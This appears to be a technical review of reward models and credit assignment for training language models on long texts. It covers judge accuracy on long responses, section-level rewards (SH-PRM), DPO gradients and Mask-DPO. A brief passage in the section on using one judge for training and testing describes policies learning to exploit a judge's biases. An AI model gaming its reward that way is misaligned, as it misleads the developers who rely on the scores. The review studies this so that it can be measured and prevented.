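where $l_{\text{resp}}$ is the length in tokens. If this means that an 8,000-token response contained eight errors at once, GPT-4o had more chances to find one in a long response and still did worse. But the position of "the error" would then make little sense, and 100 instructions with eight lengths and two kinds of error would give only 1,600 pairs. The stated total fits a different reading, in which an 8,000-token response supplied eight pairs with one error each:

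$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 8) \times 2 = 7{,}200$$

If that reading is right, one error made up a much smaller share of a long response than of a short one. GPT-4o's decline might then come from the greater length, the error's smaller share, or both. Varying the number of errors separately from the length would distinguish these explanations.

There would also be about 100 pairs for each combination of length, position and type of error. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on 100 pairs is about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to show a broad pattern, but small differences between neighbouring positions are probably noise.

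### Scoring one response or choosing among four

The wider benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning, and has no planted errors. Its responses average about 3,000 tokens. The mathematics tasks use pairs of responses. In the other tasks, a reward model succeeds only if it prefers one good response to all three worse ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

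The best classifiers and the best generative judges both scored around 75% overall. But most classifiers got only about 70% of the mathematics pairs right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a generative judge, got 90.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute its score to its ability to write out its reasoning before deciding.

The judges managed these results by reading all the candidates together and choosing the best. When they scored each response separately, their accuracy collapsed:

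| Judge | Choosing the best, all tasks (%) | Scoring separately, all tasks (%) | Scoring separately, question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 53.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 40.8 | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2 | 36.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 41.1 | 14.2 |

Part of the reason is that judges often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counted a tie between the good response and any worse one as a failure. In the last column, four of the five judges fell below the 25% that random, untied scores would achieve, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 9.3%. Ties are a more plausible explanation for this than a consistent preference for bad answers.

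Counting a tie as an error is harsh, but ties are a problem in training. If a judge gives every response in a GRPO group 8 out of 10, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about which response was better. A classifier seldom gives ties because its scores have many decimal places, although a tiny difference between two scores may not mean much.

Three smaller models fine-tuned for judging failed to return a valid answer between 47% and 74% of the time when they had to score single responses. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training that had taught the models only to compare two responses.

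The benchmark's labels also come from language models. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o scored the responses against criteria it had written for each instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the ranking. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that using such labels to evaluate judges may be circular. This is fair, though GPT-4o's own choices matched the labels only 60.9% of the time, so the labels don't just record its first impressions. The objection doesn't apply to the planted-error test, because the people who inserted the error know which copy is worse.

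It is also unclear whether long responses lower the overall scores much. On RewardBench 2, an earlier benchmark whose responses average about 312 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 72.3 and GPT-4o scored 64.9. On the long-form benchmark, they scored 74.6 and 60.9. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest a general collapse on long text. A judge can also score well on a benchmark and still be weak at detecting single errors, because a response that is worse overall usually contains many clues.

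### Newer judges and longer texts

No published study appears to have repeated the planted-error test on judges from 2026. Chen and colleagues did test how length affects four of these judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6), using responses that averaged about 9,250 tokens and labels from human experts. They sorted each of six datasets by length and compared the judges' accuracy from the shortest quarter to the longest. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, on checking long solutions and on one of two sets of research reports. On the other set of reports it peaked in the second-shortest quarter, and on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts. The effect of length seems to depend on the task, so GPT-4o's steady decline looks less likely to be a general pattern.

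The judges were not very reliable at any length. Across eight model configurations, each with up to four kinds of guidance, the average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but included only a few sentences on the uncertainty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. No planted-error test would catch this omission, because an omission has no position in the text.

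A model's choice between two long responses can depend on which one it sees first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier preference in 55.6% of pairs. Developers can run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of model calls.

Older judges also struggled when the source material was long. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave four generative judges a question, a document and two responses, and varied the length of the document. Most were accurate with less than 1,000 tokens of material, but by about 4,000 tokens all four had fallen below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B got 0% on one of the tasks. Some of the failures were probably invalid answers, because guessing would score above 0% and judges often ignored the required format or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. Retraining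 on long material raised one 7-billion-parameter judge from 27.5% to 43.7% on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9%, and guessing would give 37.5%, so both were only slightly better than guessing.

The closest thing to a position test on 2026 judges used agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real agent runs, then tested whether six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find it. The best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. The runs averaged around 30 steps, so the judges did far better than chance, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake about half the time. The judges missed by the most steps on the longest runs.

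Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges find it much easier to tell whether a run failed than where it failed, but their figures for the two coding tasks support this only weakly. They measure detection by F1, which combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best F1 scores were 69.9% on software engineering and 88.2% on computer use. But 51% of the software-engineering runs and 75% of the computer-use runs had failed, so a judge that called every run a failure would score about 68% and 86%, only slightly below the best judges.

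The skill seems to be learnable. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled mistakes, and it scored 90.2% at picking successful runs from a set of attempts on a benchmark of terminal tasks, against 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result may not carry over to essays, because an agent run records the results of its actions, while a false sentence in an essay produces no error message.

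### Do people notice?

The people labelling a text can also overlook errors before a reward model scores it. In the financial study, two second-year finance students reviewed 100 documents. They caught 61% of the errors that required only general knowledge, 45% of those that required financial knowledge and 44% of those that required reasoning across the document. GPT-4o caught more in every category, but between 57% and 72% of its reports were wrong, compared with about 16% of the students'. GPT-4o had also generated and screened the planted errors, which probably helped it. He and colleagues don't break down the students' results by position, so we can't tell whether people also miss more errors in the middle of a document.

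Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested the effect of length directly by showing 24 professionals pieces of AI reasoning, some with a wrong conclusion. They estimated that people rejected the faulty pieces 25% of the time when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. This pattern is fragile because only seven of the 15 items were faulty, two or three for each length, so one unusually easy question could produce the peak. Even the long pieces had at most 150 words.

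*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers with its own expert authors and found that the crowdworkers were generally less likely to detect factual errors, and that the gap widened when the text was more assertive. A wrong dose stated confidently in a long answer may therefore get past both the labeller and the reward model trained on the labeller's choices.

### What an undetected error costs the policy

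Suppose the policy writes two copies of the drug answer, one with the tenfold dose and one with the correct dose, and the reward model gives both a 25. GRPO then gives both the same advantage, whatever the other responses in the group scored, so the policy is not penalized for the wrong dose.

Redistributing the score within the response would not help. Under the sentence rewards from Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment, a wrong dose that left the score unchanged would get a reward of zero, the same as a harmless sentence. PPO's value model can't identify the error either, because it is trained to predict the same scores. To penalise the dose, a developer has to add new information, such as an annotator's mark or a separate check of each claim.

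A judge that detects errors only some of the time still trains the policy to avoid them, but more weakly. Suppose a judge labels pairs for DPO, and its accuracy is 60% for errors in the middle and 90% for errors at the end. Out of 100 pairs with a middle error, 60 labels push the policy away from the error and 40 push it towards the error. If the policy starts with no preference between the two copies, each label pushes equally hard, so the net effect is the same as 20 correct labels, compared with 80 for errors at the end. The labels would push the policy four times as hard to avoid a mistake at the end as to avoid the same mistake in the middle.

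Those accuracies are invented for the arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues did not train a policy with either of their reward models. Training such a policy and counting the errors in each part of its responses would test the prediction.

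## Rewarding each paragraph of a report separately

A judge may overlook one bad paragraph in a long report, and even if the paragraph lowers the score, GRPO spreads the penalty over the whole text. One remedy for both problems is to score each part of the report separately and train each part on its own score. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried this on research reports with a method called SH-PRM (short-horizon process reward method), using policies of 8 and 32 billion parameters.

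### Eight versions of one section

The training data came from 1,378 synthetic research tasks, each with an outline of three to six sections. In each training example, the policy receives the user's question, the full outline, the text of the earlier sections and the title of the next one, then writes eight versions of that section. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a generative judge, scores each version from 0 to 5 on adherence to the section title, coherence with the preceding text and relevance to the user's question.

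Each version's reward is the average of its three scores. SH-PRM then computes advantages as GRPO does, but compares the eight versions of one section instead of whole responses. Xu and colleagues call these units paragraphs, but they average 1,480 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, so "section" describes them better.

Suppose GRPO compares the three drug answers paragraph by paragraph, and Answer C's paragraphs score 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Answer A then gets an advantage of 1.00 for its excellent first paragraph and −1.12 for its fourth, which contains the tenfold dose. With a single total, both paragraphs got an advantage of 0.58. SH-PRM's comparison is even fairer, because all eight versions of a section follow the same earlier text.

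This only works if the judge notices the wrong dose, and none of SH-PRM's three criteria covers factual accuracy. A fluent section with a dose ten times too high could score 5 on all of them. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes another report-writing system, whose paragraph rewards do include a check of factual claims against their citations. SH-PRM also averages its three scores, so the policy learns which section did badly but not on which criteria.

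### Splitting the update between sections

Xu and colleagues support their method with a derivation. A report's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sections, just as it is for tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per section. If the reward for a report with $T$ sections is the sum of the section rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_T$, the update to section $t$ is

$$g_t^{\text{whole}} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\,\Big(r_t + \sum_{k \neq t} r_k\Big)$$

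where $y_t$ is the text of section $t$ and $s_t$ is everything the policy had in front of it when it began that section. SH-PRM keeps only the section's own reward:

$$g_t^{\text{section}} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\; r_t$$

Xu and colleagues call the sum over the other sections interference and regard it as a structural flaw in whole-response rewards. The algebra is correct if the whole-response reward is a sum, though in their main comparison it is a single overall score from the judge, which need not equal any sum. But whether the other sections' rewards are useless depends on whether those sections come before or after section $t$.

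The rewards of earlier sections are already fixed when the policy starts section $t$. For any earlier section $k$, the average contribution to the update, given $s_t$, is

$$r_k \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) \;=\; r_k\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) \;=\; r_k\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities of all possible sections add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Earlier rewards therefore add noise to any single update but cancel out on average, so a developer can safely drop them. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) gives this proof for reinforcement learning in general.

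The proof fails for later sections, because their rewards can depend on what section $t$ contains. Suppose a policy is equally likely to open a report in either of two ways:

| Opening section | Its own reward | Reward of the next section | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the key terms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Tells a vivid anecdote | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If training uses only the opening's own reward, the anecdote scores 1 point higher and becomes more likely, even though the definitions score 2 points higher in total. The definitions prepared for the next section and helped it score well, but SH-PRM's formula doesn't count that benefit in the opening's reward.

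The whole-report update is thus correct on average if the aim is to raise the total reward, which weakens Xu and colleagues' claim that its problem is more than statistical noise. Dropping the rewards for earlier paragraphs reduces noise without losing any real credit, while dropping those for later paragraphs loses some. Dropping the later rewards can still be worthwhile when training is short and noisy.

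A compromise is to give each section its own reward and all later ones. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) estimates that dropping only the earlier rewards roughly halves the noise from rewards without introducing bias. In a six-section report, the average section would then receive 3.5 rewards instead of 6. Xu and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison, though it would have shown how much the later rewards matter.

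### How much noise the other sections add

Xu and colleagues argue that the noise grows with the number of sections, and grows fastest when a report's sections tend to be good together or bad together. The second claim doesn't hold under GRPO. If all the sections of a report rose and fell in quality together, the total would rank reports exactly as each section's own score does, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove the difference in scale.

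*SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch between the whole-response advantage and a segment's own advantage as their average squared difference, which equals $2(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the correlation between them. The mismatch is zero when section rewards are perfectly correlated, and rises to 1 with four independent sections whose rewards vary equally, since $\kappa$ is then $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. Separate rewards should therefore help most when a report has many sections of uneven quality.

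### Can the coherence score restore the lost credit?

Xu and colleagues say their coherence and adherence scores bring the links between sections back into the local reward. The coherence score does this in only one direction, because the judge compares each section with the text before it. If section two doesn't follow from section one, section two loses reward even when section one is at fault. In the example above, a coherence score would encourage the policy to write a second section that fits an anecdotal opening, but not to open with definitions.

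*MONA* (2025) describes a closer substitute. It also trains an agent without rewards from later steps, to prevent strategies that exploit the reward over several steps. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, it adds an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful a step is likely to be later. For reports, a judge could read the outline and score how well a section prepares for the ones that follow. This forecast might be wrong, but it would at least give the opening some credit.

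The experiments with Qwen3-32B don't show how much credit the coherence score recovers. Removing it lowered the result on DeepResearch Bench, the main benchmark, from 38.84 to 36.04. Removing adherence lowered it to 36.36, and removing relevance lowered it to 35.03, slightly below the untrained model. Since removing any one of the three criteria erased most of the improvement, either the criteria work only in combination or results vary a good deal between training runs.

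### Results on DeepResearch Bench

DeepResearch Bench has 100 research questions. A judge scores each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and compares it with a strong reference report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the formula:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

Scores range from 0 to 100, and 50 means a report is as good as the reference. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same documents for each question, so differences in score reflect writing and not search.

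| Policy | Untrained | Best of eight samples | Whole-response reward | One score per section | Three scores per section (SH-PRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 34.80 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 35.92 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 26.85 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

SH-PRM ranked first on all three models. For Qwen3-32B, the formula implies quality of about 56% of the reference's with a whole-response reward and about 64% with section rewards.

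In the fourth column, where the judge gave each section a single overall score, Qwen3-32B reached only 36.48, less than half a point above the whole-response result. Most of the gain on this model, the largest, came from asking the judge three specific questions instead of one general one. On the two smaller models, scoring by section and splitting the score into three each added 1 to 2 points.

The whole-response baseline was also weak. It improved Qwen3-32B by 0.18 points, and on Qwen3-8B it did worse than sampling eight reports from the untrained model and picking the best. Training with a whole-response reward collapsed around step 80 unless Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty, and with the penalty it soon stopped improving. Section rewards seem to make training more stable, which is valuable in itself, but a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

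These scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) lists Google's Gemini Deep Research at 49.71 on the same benchmark, well ahead of any of these policies, but the benchmark's judge has changed. The original judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an official setup with GPT-5.5. Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

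They also had three experienced annotators rank the reports from the untrained, whole-response and SH-PRM models for all 100 questions, without knowing which model wrote which report. The published mean ranks are 2.72, 2.41 and 1.84, where lower is better. These figures can't all be right, because the mean ranks of three reports must add up to 6 (1 + 2 + 3), and these add up to 6.97.

The paper's appendix also reports how often each model beat the others, and those figures are consistent. SH-PRM beat the whole-response policy in 56% of comparisons and the untrained model in 60%, and the whole-response policy beat the untrained model in 56%. A model's mean rank is 1 plus its chance of losing to each of the other two, which gives:

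| Model | Published mean rank | Mean rank implied by the win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.72 | 2.16 |
| Whole-response reward | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| SH-PRM | 1.84 | 1.84 |

The order is the same, but SH-PRM's lead over the whole-response policy shrinks from 0.57 to 0.16. If all 300 rankings were independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 56 to 44 about 4% of the time. The three annotators ranked the same reports, so the true figure is probably higher. People seem to slightly prefer SH-PRM's reports.

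### Better scores or better placement?

Unlike the whole-response method, SH-PRM has the judge score each section separately and applies each score only to that section. To separate the effects of these two changes, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an intermediate version that scores each section but applies the total to the whole report. The last column shows results on WritingBench, a second benchmark with a wide range of writing tasks.

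| Reward for Qwen3-8B | DeepResearch Bench | Instruction-following only | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole report | 33.42 | 42.23 | 63.7 |
| Section scores, summed at the end | 34.16 | 39.51 | 68.8 |
| Section scores, each used for its own section | 35.61 | 42.55 | 70.6 |

On DeepResearch Bench, better scores added 0.74 points and placement added 1.45, about two thirds of the total gain. On WritingBench, better scores added more than placement did, 5.1 points compared with 1.8. Both effects are probably real, but we can't tell from these results which is generally larger. The experiment is still a better test than the 2023 question-answering experiment, which had no version that summed the same scores at the end.

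Xu and colleagues gave the in-between version a larger group of candidates. They take its lower score as evidence that noise alone can't explain SH-PRM's advantage. A larger group averages out some noise, but other sections' scores still enter every update, so noise remains a possible explanation.

### Differences in how the policies wrote

The appendix shows that the two policies in the main comparison had different rewards and also wrote different kinds of text during training, which makes the comparison less clean. The whole-response policy wrote complete reports of about 6,400 tokens in one pass. The SH-PRM policy wrote a single section of about 1,480 tokens, and the sections before it came from a reference text.

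SH-PRM therefore had an easier task during training, because its policy always continued from good text, while the whole-response policy had to build on its own earlier mistakes. But SH-PRM's policy got no training in recovering from such mistakes, such as correcting a wrong dose in the next section instead of repeating it.

The theory also applies differently when every section follows reference text, because what the policy writes in section two can't influence section three. The later rewards then contain no credit for section two, and including them would only add noise. If the in-between version also used reference text, its 1.45-point deficit measures the harm from that noise, not how much credit SH-PRM would lose when a policy writes whole reports.

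The two judge prompts differed too. SH-PRM's judge scored adherence, coherence and relevance. The whole-response judge gave one score for usability, relevance and fluency, and its prompt included only a shortened context. The appendix lists a maximum sequence length of 4,096 tokens and describes the settings as consistent across experiments. If that limit applied to the whole-response policy, it would have cut off a typical report about two thirds of the way through.

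All the trained models received the same prompt at test time. (The paper's main text says that the models always output the most likely token, but its appendix describes random sampling at a temperature of 0.6.) But the 2.81-point gap on Qwen3-32B reflects several changes together, and only part of it is due to where the rewards were applied.

### One judge for training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Flash both supplied the rewards and scored the finished reports. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias in the judge affects all the methods equally. That would be true if the bias were fixed, but training can teach a policy to exploit it, and a policy that trains more effectively will exploit it more. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by grading responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the first judge's scores keep rising during training while the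 second's do not, the policy is learning to exploit the first judge's biases.

Xu and colleagues made a smaller check of this kind by having a Qwen judge score the reports from the Qwen3-8B models. It ranked the three in the same order, but saw smaller differences:

| Judge | Untrained | Whole-response reward | SH-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, overall | 29.49 | 33.42 | 35.61 |
| Qwen, overall | 33.95 | 35.01 | 36.20 |
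| Gemini 2.5 Flash, insight | 22.73 | 26.41 | 29.56 |
| Qwen, insight | 31.47 | 31.25 | 31.46 |

SH-PRM's lead over the whole-response policy fell from 2.19 points to 1.19. The Qwen judge's scores showed no gain in insight over the untrained model, whereas Gemini's showed a gain of almost 7 points. The Qwen judge's overall scores are also hard to reconcile with its scores for the four qualities. SH-PRM's overall score was 2.25 points above the untrained model's, but none of the four rose by more than 0.82, and a weighted average can't rise by more than the largest rise among its components unless the weights change.

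Gemini 2.5 Flash has a good record on narrower tasks. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reports that it agreed with people in 96% of cases where they found that a web page supported a statement, and in 92% where they found that it didn't. But checking a citation is much easier than deciding whether an analysis is insightful. The choice of judge can also change what a policy learns. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model under five judges that used the same list of criteria. The spread between the results was about as large as the gap between the trained and untrained models.

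### Combining local and whole-response rewards

If section rewards lose some credit and whole-response rewards are noisy, a mixture of the two might do better than either alone. Several studies from 2026 tested this.

Kim and colleagues worked with image captions, using models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the policy described several unrelated photographs in a row, so the quality of one description didn't affect the next. In every setting, giving each description its own advantage worked better than averaging the same scores into one reward. In another task, the policy captioned the linked panels of scientific figures. Separate advantages improved the individual captions but slightly lowered the score for the caption as a whole. An equal blend of separate and whole-caption advantages matched or beat both methods on both measures, and GPT-4o also preferred its captions.

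This fits well with the theory that segment rewards alone are enough when the segments are independent, but not when they depend on each other. But the whole-caption reward was a new score rather than a sum of the panel scores, so blending it in also gave the policy extra information.

In *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture on research paper introductions, which are closer to Xu and colleagues' reports. They trained policies to write each introduction in four parts (background, problem, method and contributions), with an advantage for each part and another for the whole. On Qwen3-8B, the full method scored 84.7 on a composite measure, against 83.9 without the whole-text reward and 80.6 without the separate advantages. On Qwen2.5-7B, the differences were under 1 point. Much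 of the composite measures similarity to the original introduction, which is also what the policy trained on.

Local rewards alone can fail badly when a task has a single right answer. In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded each stretch of a maths solution for how much it raised the policy's probability of the correct answer. Accuracy was 50.1% with this signal alone, 68.8% with only a reward for the final answer, and 72.0% with both. A step can raise the probability of the right answer without leading the policy to it, so training still needs a reward for the final answer.

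A mixture can also help for reasons other than lost credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks. The agent succeeded 84.6% of the time with credit for individual steps, 85.9% with credit for the whole attempt, and 93.1% with an even mix. The step credit already included rewards from later steps, so its weakness was probably noise. The method can compare a step only with others taken in the same situation, and there may be few of those.

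### How finely to divide a document

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of segments when training Qwen3-8B:

| Segments | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 34.26 | 35.64 | 36.95 | 33.20 | 33.58 |
| WritingBench | 64.5 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 64.3 |

Using six segments gave the best scores on both benchmarks. With eight or ten, the DeepResearch Bench score was about the same as with a whole-response reward (33.42). Xu and colleagues argue that large segments make the rewards too sparse, while small ones damage the document's coherence. The theory above suggests a possible reason for this damage. The more finely a developer divides a text, the more of a segment's effect falls on later segments, and SH-PRM ignores that part of the effect.

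However, the peak at six may not be reliable. Moving from six segments to eight lowered the score by 3.75 points on DeepResearch Bench but only 0.6 on WritingBench. The outlines in the training data had at most six sections, so dividing a report into eight or ten segments meant departing from them. All five WritingBench scores are also below the 70.6 that the same model reached in the main experiment, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way.

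Evidence from shorter texts suggests that where the boundaries fall matters as well as how many there are. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model with rewards at four levels of detail. The paper's own method starts a new segment where the next token is hard to predict, which gives phrases of up to about twenty tokens. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model, corrected for length.

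| Unit of reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.56 |
| Phrase-like segment | 31.05 |
| Single token | 27.82 |
| Phrase-like segment, scores merged into one reward | 27.15 |

The last row is the most informative because it uses the same reward model as the third and differs only in where the rewards are placed. Merging the scores removed almost all of the gain. Sentence rewards did worse than a whole-response reward mainly because they led to longer answers. Without the length correction, they won 32.9% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the whole-response reward. *Segmenting Text* also tried scoring segments with a reward model trained on whole responses, and the win rate fell to 14.4%.

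In the maths experiments, Wang and colleagues likewise found that splitting at points of high uncertainty worked better than splitting into equal lengths. Medium-sized pieces gave the best accuracy for a given training time, partly because smaller ones took longer to score. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides reward among sentences and then among the words in each, and reports better results than with either level alone.

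The best number of segments probably depends on the document. In Kim and colleagues' task with unrelated photographs, separate advantages helped about twice as much with seven descriptions as with three. A list of independent answers can probably be split into very small segments, while an argument that builds from one section to the next needs larger segments or some reward for the whole.

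## Correct sentences in rejected answers: finer signals in preference training

Rewarding each section of a report requires a judge that can score sections. Many developers have only preference pairs, where each label applies to both answers as a whole. If eight of the ten sentences in a rejected answer are true, DPO still trains the model to make all ten less likely. Developers can add information by labelling individual sentences or asking a critic to write down what is wrong. They can also use many overall labels to infer which kinds of sentences tend to appear in rejected answers, but this only makes better use of the existing labels.

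### How DPO treats a mixed answer

In DPO, a response's score is $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ and the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(u)$, where $u = \hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)$ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient. The step that reduces the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues also derive, is therefore

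$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

If the rejected answer has ten sentences $s_1, \ldots, s_{10}$, its log-probability splits into one term per sentence, and its part of the step is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u) \sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

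The factor in front of the sum depends on the pair, not the sentence, so the eight true sentences always get the same factor as the two false ones. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $u = 0$ and $\sigma(-u) = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor is −0.05 for all ten sentences. Once the chosen answer leads by $u = 2$, the factor shrinks to −0.012. The sentences' probabilities may still fall by different amounts because their gradients differ.

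The chosen answer can offset some of this penalty. If both answers open with the same three sentences, the terms for those sentences are identical and cancel exactly. If a true sentence appears in both answers after they diverge, it follows different text in each, so its terms cancel only in part. A true sentence that appears only in the rejected answer gets the full penalty. Conversely, any false sentence in the chosen answer gets a positive factor.

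### Labelling each sentence: Mask-DPO

The most direct remedy is to identify which sentences are true and leave out of the loss anything that would make a false sentence more likely or a true one less likely. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 8,046 factual questions. The model being trained wrote several answers to each question. A separate model, ANAH-v2, trained to detect false statements, then marked every sentence as correct or false. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest share became the rejected answer.

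So far this is ordinary DPO with carefully built pairs. Mask-DPO then uses the same sentence labels a second time, inside the loss:

$$M_c = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{correct}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_r = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{false}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta M_c - \beta M_r\big)$$

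The first sum runs over the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the second over the false sentences of the rejected answer. In the ten-sentence example, training makes the two false sentences less likely and gives the eight true ones a factor of zero. The true sentences stay in the context for later sentences, but Mask-DPO uses the knowledge that they are true only to stop penalising them, not to reward them.

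The table gives results on 177 test questions about topics that the training questions did not cover. FactScore, a second checker that counts individual facts, was not used to build the training pairs.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct sentences | False sentences | Correct, by ANAH-v2 (%) | Correct facts, by FactScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 461 | 476 | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4 | 23.4 |
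| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5 | 25.6 |

The counts fit the gradient argument well. Plain DPO removed more than half of the false sentences but also a few correct ones. With the mask, the policy wrote 23% more correct sentences and made fewer errors than under plain DPO.

Most of the improvement, however, came from plain DPO on these pairs, which gained 19 points over the untrained model. The mask added another 9. FactTune, an earlier method that also uses plain DPO but builds its pairs with FactScore, reached only 56.8%. The quality of the labels used to pick the winning answer seems to matter at least as much as how the loss uses them.

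The 9-point gain probably also overstates the mask's effect. ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and graded the results, and on FactScore the mask added only 2.1 points. Measured accuracy is also much lower on FactScore (25.6%, against 77.5% on ANAH-v2), perhaps because FactScore counts a fact as wrong when its reference text doesn't support it. Both checkers rank the three models in the same order.

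On a separate test of 183 biographies, Mask-DPO raised the share of correct facts from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to the 40.5% of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Part of this gain came from including fewer facts. The average number of false facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune scored 38.0% and kept 15.9 correct facts, so a user who wants a full biography might reasonably prefer FactTune's.

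Good sentence labels did not guarantee an improvement. In one variation, Gu and colleagues gave the policy a reference document when it wrote candidates for the chosen answer, which should have made them more accurate. The trained policy scored 39.4%, well below the untrained model, and its answers more than doubled in length. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between prompts with and without the document caused the drop. Training on pairs written by a different model, InternLM2-7B, gave a score of 59.4%. Mask-DPO therefore seems to need answers that the policy would write itself under the same conditions.

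The mask also works on whole sentences and handles only one kind of error. If one word is wrong, the penalty covers the whole sentence, and BALTO's experiments showed that penalizing correct text along with errors can be harmful. Training also still reinforces a true but irrelevant sentence in the chosen answer.

### What many overall labels can reveal

Sentence labels cost money or require a reliable checker, so several groups have tried to recover sentence scores from overall preferences alone. This is impossible with a single pair. If a ten-sentence answer loses, the reason might be any one of its sentences, several together, or the excellence of the other answer, and the label fits each explanation equally well.

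A large set of labels on varied answers is more informative than a single label. Suppose that in 200 pairs, exactly one answer begins by restating the question, and that answer loses 130 times. If restating made no difference, it would lose about 100 times, give or take 7, so 130 losses are very unlikely to be chance. The other sentences differ from pair to pair, and their effects roughly average out. From these labels, a reward model can learn that restating the question makes an answer less likely to be preferred, and give such a sentence a low score in an unlabelled answer.

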